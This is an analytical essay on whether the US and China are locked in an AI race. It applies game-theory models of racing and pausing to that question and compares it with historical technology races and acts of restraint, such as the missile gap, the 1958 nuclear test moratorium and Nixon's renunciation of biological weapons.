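Whether a government is willing to slow down depends largely on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, in which each player's best move depends on the other's. Most writers who apply it to AI describe the rivalry as one of two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each country's better choice whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows the American payoff in each game, on an arbitrary scale where more is better. China's payoffs are symmetrical.

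| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: 3; trust dilemma: 10 | Prisoner's dilemma: 0; trust dilemma: 0 |
| United States races | Prisoner's dilemma: 4; trust dilemma: 2 | Prisoner's dilemma: 2; trust dilemma: 1 |

The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to state the case for racing before arguing against it. The numbers for the trust dilemma come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

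In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. In the trust dilemma, holding back alone is still a mistake, but if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing only its own choice.

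Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. In the trust dilemma, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races, so holding back is better if p is above about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher expected payoff whatever p is.

Countries that want only to be safe can still end up racing, a problem known as the security dilemma. One country's precautions look like a threat to the other, which arms itself in response, and both end up less safe.

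The overtaking argument, like Gan's calculations of how long a pause could last, treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, traces this assumption to the common reply that if we don't build it, they will. The reply is a good reason not to hold back alone in either game. It justifies rejecting a mutual slowdown only if each country would cheat even when sure the other was complying.

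### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

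Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (en)

Teams therefore choose less safety when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and more safety when skill matters more than cutting corners. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, which means that differences in skill can count for twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

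| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the other teams are raises the danger, because a leading team that knows a rival is close keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. At that point the rival could catch up only by giving up safety completely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all the teams to know each other's capabilities.

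The effect of extra teams matters here because the United States and China each have several competing companies. Treating the race as one between two countries probably makes it look safer than it is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but antitrust law would make that difficult for American companies.

Their model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If one country's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a country with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. When m is 60, it almost always wins.

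More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut corners when they learn they are level. In the main example, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers know how effort turns into progress. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, since companies have long improved their models by adding compute. Even accurate estimates that China is only a few months behind may therefore make American companies less careful.

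In a later version, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Both countries then choose less safety, because caution still slows each one down but the other's recklessness can undo the benefit. If two bitter enemies know nothing about their capabilities and contribute equally to overall safety, each may choose only half as much safety as in the earlier version.

Anthropic expects a large American lead to make safety easier. Whether it does depends partly on how hostile the countries are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this kind of model, a wider gap between leader and follower raises the risk when hostility is high.

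### The cost at which pausing pays

In these models, a disaster is never worse than a bitter rival's victory. A government that feared human extinction more than Chinese dominance would choose differently, and Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence should have this fear. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. A rival that saw this advantage coming would then have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country.

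This is a strong reply to people who believe superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide a war but also easy to control. But it doesn't show that both countries would rather hold back, because a government that trusted its own engineers might value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a cautious government builds superintelligence anyway. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk. It would choose differently if it put the risk of losing control above 20 percent, or if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

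In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), at the research organisation RAND, found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which had argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities. The paper also calculates a threshold for the harm from losing control.

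- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both countries and can be larger than the value of winning.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead. It equals 1/m in the formula for decisiveness.

The assumed chance that a country causes a catastrophe is 15 percent if it races and wins, and zero if it pauses. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

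Suppose the countries are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time, and since losing is worth nothing, each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 percent. It wins safely 85 percent of those times and causes a catastrophe the other 15 percent, so its expected payoff is

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 when C is above 1.59. So a country that expects its rival to pause should pause too if, relative to coming second, a catastrophe is more than 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. If it expects its rival to race, pausing leaves it only an 18 percent chance of winning, and a similar calculation shows that pausing is better only when C is above 8.86.

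If both countries race, each has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C, which is always less than the 0.5 each would get if both paused. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59 and a trust dilemma when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. The results change if one country leads by 0.2. Racing gives a boost of 0.15, so if pausing sets a country back six months, this lead is equivalent to eight months. The leader would then win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused.

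| Stable result | Name in the model | Cost C if the countries are level | Cost C if one leads by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | Preemption | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Subversion | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

The leader's pause in the third row is unilateral restraint. In the model, if the countries are level, pausing while the rival races cuts a country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent and the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent. With the longer lead, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent. The overtaking argument is therefore strong when the countries are level and much weaker when the lead is long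 enough to absorb the delay. The model also leaves out diffusion, which would reduce what the leader gives up by pausing.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the countries are level and the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, a country that expects its rival to pause should pause too once C is above 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty similarly lowers the threshold to 0.76. But if racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the threshold rises to 2.93.

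Countries that pause in this model still build superintelligence, but do so safely, and one of them wins. The result therefore supports slow and careful development more directly than it supports the moratorium in the paper's title, under which nobody would win. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk, which favours pausing.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, even if they misjudge it. Roussel and colleagues think this perception of danger is growing, and cite expert warnings, public opinion and official actions since 2023, including Biden's order on safety tests. That evidence is weaker for the Trump administration, which revoked the order and has rejected calls to slow down. If one government fears a loss of control much more than the other, it may pause while its rival races, even if neither is ahead.

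### How bad is coming second?

The winner's advantage expresses mathematically the fourth premise of the overtaking argument, that a rival's lead would be worse than the harm that caution prevents. The worst case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". If a lead of a few months could give one side that advantage, coming second would be almost as bad as a catastrophe.

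Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI could let one country overwhelm the other. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly less advanced. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and factories can't produce these as fast as software improves. A long lead would be hard to keep, because a rival can distil the leader's models or steal them. In 2025, AI companies generally ranked at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the best-funded state attackers. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

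The opposing argument is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap before the rival copied anything. AI might also improve the leader's cybersecurity enough to prevent theft. Rendall and colleagues report fears that an AI this advanced could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also report that James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

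Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid self-improvement would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason to fear rapid self-improvement, but it doesn't reassure a government that thinks its rival might keep control. Their doubts are persuasive for a lead of a few months between two nuclear powers. They are less persuasive if AI takes over most AI research, which is also when loss of control becomes most likely, so the fear of coming second and the fear of a catastrophe tend to rise together.

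They revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma to reflect their doubts. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would still race.

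Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation has its own benefits and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The second claim is plausible, given how officials in both countries already cite each other's programmes. But their case leaves open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a situation they consider unrealistic. Supporters of the overtaking argument often have this situation in mind.

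Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of losing control was a reason to race. In 2024 he wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra safety work, much as Amodei later proposed. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They also note reasons to doubt that China would attack: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. However, the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

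A government can also try to make coming second less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In Roussel's model, this would lower W and make a pause easier to justify. It would also help if the United States lost the race without having paused.

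### Making restraint believable

The leading country can influence how much its rival fears coming second. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country could practise this kind of restraint while building AI as fast as possible. But if China believed such a promise, it would have less reason to race or to attack American data centres.

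A promise is more believable when breaking it would harm whoever made it. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about harms that seem large today, such as a damaged reputation. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may want different things once domination is within reach.

A country can't prove its good faith by spending money now. An aggressive country has even more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an attack while it finishes its AI, so it would be willing to spend the same amount. A deposit that the country loses only if it breaks its promise not to attack is more informative. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. However, nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and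 an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

Patell and Guest also discuss AI systems that would refuse to help with such an attack. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would need to know that the United States had no secret models without this limit. More ordinary measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone. Several together might be enough if China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, because then the United States only has to make attacking its AI projects look less worthwhile.

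A promise to slow down is easier to test in one respect, because inspectors can look for large training runs in progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect in a trust dilemma, since neither country wants to cheat if it believes the other is complying. They also expect work on superintelligence to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which seems doubtful now that companies sell the same general-purpose models they use for AI research. Citing research on arms control, they acknowledge that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that if the agreement then collapsed, two countries that had learned they were nearly level might cut safety further.

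Deterrence would change the incentives to race without relying on promises. In 2025 Eric Schmidt and two co-authors proposed that countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. If the threat worked, a country could no longer win by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but could only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Sabotage could also lead to war.

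A leader can offer a reward instead. In *The IAEA Solution*, a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement as long as each country gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither very small nor very large. It would also conflict with the current American policy of limiting what China can learn and buy.

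### Assumed payoffs and divided governments

These models cannot show which game the United States and China are playing, because the answer depends on payoffs that researchers choose. In Roussel and colleagues' example with two evenly matched countries, a government that sets C at 1 should race, while one that sets it at 2 should pause if it trusts its rival. No experiment can measure C before superintelligence exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond how they rank. The models are more useful for finding contradictory beliefs, such as the view that superintelligence is powerful enough to decide a war but not dangerous enough to justify caution.

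Most of these models also reduce years of competition to a single choice. Real governments can slow down a little, watch what the rival does and speed up again, so a first step toward restraint is less risky than it appears in the payoff tables. But repeated choices can also make a pause less stable. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to remain rational only until a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the opponent.

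The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. In the United States, companies choose how fast to train, officials control exports, and a president thinking about the next election may not value a benefit ten years away. An American company may race mainly against another American company and would keep racing if China stopped. A Chinese official could therefore see American laboratories speeding up and conclude that Washington had decided to race, when it had only decided not to regulate them.

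## Earlier technology races and earlier acts of restraint

In the 1940s, the 1950s and the 1980s, Americans raced against competitors that were further behind than they feared. The United States has also held back on a technology several times while a rival continued. This section describes what leaders believed about their rivals in these cases, what was true, and the consequences of the mistake or the restraint.

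### The German atomic bomb

Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, said the project "was built on fear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Physicists who had fled Hitler urged the American and British governments to develop an atomic bomb before Germany did. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led part of the American research, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence reports to go on and assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew. This was largely true, but the two governments drew opposite conclusions from the same physics.

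Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in the same month as Compton's warning, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

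Germany held back from building an atomic bomb mainly because of the cost. After the war, the British held ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg at first attributed the report to "some dilettante in America", according to Walker in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. Heisenberg also said that in the spring of 1942 his group would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. Some of the scientists soon began to say that they had never wanted Hitler to have a bomb, but Erich Bagge, one of the ten, privately called it absurd to say this of the whole group.

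The Americans were slow to give up their fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while real doubts remained. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who then left the laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States went on to drop the bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

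The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to rush to build a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence could have freed the money for other weapons and delayed the nuclear age. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its results. Walker finds it hard to imagine an atomic bomb in the summer of 1945, or an arms race straight afterwards, without the German threat. Walker's view is plausible for the 1940s, but physicists in many countries knew about nuclear fission, and some government would probably have built a bomb eventually.

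### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that the country was mass-producing ICBMs, and that June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that was long secret, compares American intelligence's February 1960 forecast with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis found.

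| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast of the agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had already noticed that the Soviets were testing more slowly than expected, and had concluded that this was not a crash programme. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the first missiles, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Because the tests continued, the analysts assumed large deployments would follow.

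Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also blame Soviet secrecy and American self-interest. The Air Force, which would get more missiles if the Soviet threat was large, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. A 1968 CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the effect of the 1957 Soviet advances on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but Khrushchev's boasts and Sputnik would have caused alarm whatever the estimates were.

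America's first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The Air Force still estimated about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs ready by then, and Bird and Bird think it had probably led since 1959.

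The fear had some basis. In the same document, the agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. A later estimate in the records of the Office of the Historian gives 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1964, so the Soviet force reached the size forecast for mid-1961 two to three years late. American officials misjudged Soviet aims much less than they misjudged the timing.

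Washington responded to the events of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) defends the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's view that the United States did not instigate the arms race. The 1961 estimate offers this view some support, because the agencies believed that the Soviets had begun urgent work on their second missile in about 1958, before the United States had deployed any ICBMs. The Soviet build-up was therefore not simply a reply to the American one.

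### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest precedent for the fear of losing the lead in AI is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project, which began in 1982. Japan's trade ministry wanted to build computers that could reason and understand what their users wanted. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project spent 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers.

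Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips when Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on one broad class of AI technology. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Kahn's plan became a programme on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Kahn already believed that the budget cuts of the 1970s had left university researchers short of money. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Kahn and Cooper used a foreign plan to get money for research they already wanted, as Schmidt would do in 2017. American companies responded to Japan by forming a research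 consortium, MCC, and *Project START* lists European and British programmes that also began as answers to "Japan's challenge".

Japan missed its main goals. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report that the Japanese government was offering the project's software free to anyone, even foreigners, after failing to produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. The planners' choice of technology had seemed wise in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in another direction. The project had some successes. Computer experts at Argonne, an American national laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that they were impressed by its work on parallel computing, in which many processors share a task.

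The American programme did not produce thinking machines either. DARPA cancelled its self-driving land vehicle and in the late 1980s quietly shifted the effort towards faster computers. The programme's speech recognition work met or exceeded its goals, and some people credit one of its logistics programs with saving enough during the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the money spent on AI. DARPA's response alone cost about 2.4 times as much as the Japanese project. The fear was mistaken, but it led to useful American research. Nobody had proposed slowing computer research for safety, so the race did not lead to less caution.

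Japan was still a formidable competitor. In an interview with EIG (2024), Jeffrey Ding said that Japan had started at about 30 percent of American productivity and at one point came within 5 percent. Frey (2025), in *How America outcompeted Japan*, sees the same anxiety about China in Washington today. But Americans in 1982 inferred a coming Japanese lead in AI from Japan's success in chips and the size of a government plan. The evidence on China is much better now because anyone can test its models, and by those tests China is months behind. The Japanese case is a closer match for the alarm of 2017, when Americans were also judging a rival by a government plan.

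### The pause in nuclear tests

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The last Soviet test before the pause took place on 3 November. None of the three governments had signed a treaty or allowed inspections. The United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960.

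On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear tests in 65 days, including the largest man-made explosion ever. At a meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official named Scoville estimated that the Soviets had been preparing the logistics since the spring and had pursued design work vigorously since 1958. The testing pause had stopped explosions, which other countries could detect, but not preparations for them.

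The United States and the Soviet Union had both refrained from nuclear testing for almost three years when the Soviet Union decided to resume. President Kennedy said in the *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the Soviet decision left the United States to decide what its own interests required, and within days he ordered underground tests. American tests in the Pacific did not resume until the next year because the United States had taken its facilities apart. The delay gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months in large tests, but the United States had about ten times as many ICBMs and stayed ahead.

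The episode made American officials more opposed to informal pauses. The Office of the Historian's *October 1961* lists a letter in which Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium", which then meant one without inspections. Two years later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty reduced fallout, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, judges that it also helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. An agreement to limit the visible part of AI development, such as large training runs or public releases, could similarly leave the rest of the work to continue out of sight.

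### Biological weapons

President Nixon's decision on biological weapons is the clearest American case of unilateral restraint. On 25 November 1969 he renounced their use and limited research to defence, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. He also ordered the army to destroy its stockpile. Nixon warned that the weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the announcement was also meant to persuade the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare.

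In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed.

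Most of this fits the overtaking argument, since the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret and passed the United States, which had stopped. But the United States lost little. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the only known deaths from the Soviet programme were of Soviet citizens. The convention also created a norm against biological weapons, which no government today admits to having. Nixon gave up weapons that his armed forces could do without, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up frontier AI would be. But the case for renouncing a weapon that its owner can't control would also apply to superintelligence, if it turned out to be such a weapon.

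### The supersonic airliner

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing. Britain and France had already flown Concorde, and the Soviet Union had flown the Tupolev Tu-144. Supporters warned that America would lose its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost, sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

The rival programs continued and lost money. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, and the Tu-144 made just 55 passenger flights. Boeing prospered by selling slower aircraft. The United States wrote off about $1 billion in public money, and thousands of people lost their jobs, but the country stayed ahead in airliners for decades. Supporters of the American supersonic aircraft had correctly predicted that the rivals would continue, but they overestimated what the rivals would gain. Congress was both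 cautious and lucky. Many members voted against the aircraft because of its price, and fuel became much more expensive a few years later.

### Commerce, copying and self-improvement

A president could end American nuclear tests with an order, because only the government carried them out. Boeing would not build the supersonic airliner without a subsidy, so Congress could end the project by withholding money. AI companies get money from customers and investors, so a government that wanted to stop them would need a law and a way to enforce it. The companies would also lose revenue immediately, a loss the military did not face when Nixon restricted weapons programs.

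*What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines cases in which people avoided or delayed technologies closer to AI in value: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers. The value at stake ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but it was unclear who could have captured it, so the real temptation may have been nearer to $10 billion. AI companies can charge for their models directly, which makes the temptation harder to resist. AI Impacts also found that social norms are powerful when enforceable regulation backs them, and that scientists have the most influence at an early stage, which AI is well past.

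The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test its own atomic bomb, even with stolen designs, whereas Chinese companies match American AI models within months, partly by learning from them. An American sprint therefore helps China more than the American bomb programme helped the Soviet Union, and an American halt would deprive China of more. The Soviet biological weapons programme did not slow down when the United States ended its own, but it relied on Soviet laboratories rather than new American products.

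The greatest difference is that AI may improve itself, whereas a missile can't design the next missile. A country that was two or three years behind in missiles could still deter an attack once it had enough of them, so coming second was tolerable. Coming second in AI might not be tolerable if AI takes over AI research and a lead of a few months keeps growing. The fact that countries lost little by coming second in airliners or germ weapons is weak evidence about that kind of race. It is more relevant to AI as a product for offices and factories, where a country can buy or copy what others have invented.

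Belfield and Ruhl applied the lessons of the nuclear cases to AI in July 2022, before ChatGPT. They dismissed the "frothier warnings" about an AI gap because the United States and its allies dominated chips, influential research and talent. That argument is less convincing now because, although American companies still lead, Chinese models are much closer to matching theirs than the Soviet missile force was to matching America's in 1960. Belfield and Ruhl also cited the AI expert Missy Cummings, who pointed out that a country can easily fake advances in AI and so provoke others into chasing abilities that nobody has. That warning has held up better, because outsiders can check a released model but not a company's or ministry's claims about an unreleased one.

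### How far six cases can go

In each case of restraint, at least one rival carried on or was the first to resume, but the United States suffered no lasting harm. This is some support for the third premise of the overtaking argument, that a rival would keep advancing, and some evidence against the fourth, that the rival's lead would be worse than the harm caution prevents. In the cases where Americans feared a rival's progress, they misjudged what it was trying to build or how close it was, which is evidence against trusting the first two premises without good intelligence.

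Six cases would be too few to establish a rule even if they were a random sample, and they are not. If rivals carried on only 37 percent of the time when a leader held back, they would still do so in three cases out of three about once in 20 samples. People remember the missile gap because it was an error, and a list of well-known errors will make fear of a rival look unfounded. A different list could include the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date, so in that race the leader underestimated its rival.

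Many of the best examples of restraint are hard to see. Maas, a legal scholar, has listed about 160 technologies that people may have delayed or left unbuilt, and says that many of them need much more study. Not all of them involved a decision to hold back. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, he notes that English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that research on other technologies did not simply move to places with laxer rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an obvious exception, though it was already under way when its rival held back. Some sceptics reply that restraint only postpones a technology that somebody will eventually build, but postponement would be enough for supporters of pacing.

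A comparison within a single case can be more reliable than a count across several. In February 1960, with hardly any photographs, the American agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 350 to 450 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. In September 1961, with satellite pictures, the same agencies forecast 75 to 125 for the same date, and the Soviets had 91. The rival and most of the institutions were the same, and the Air Force still wanted its missiles. The biggest change between the two forecasts was how much of the Soviet Union the Americans could see.

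## Polls, survey experiments and policy games

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans many times whether a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the harm that caution prevents, which is partly a question of values. Most respondents chose caution, often even when the question mentioned China, but most also wanted the United States to stay ahead.

### Polls that leave China out

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 percent. None of the five questions mentions China. The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart in September, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap.

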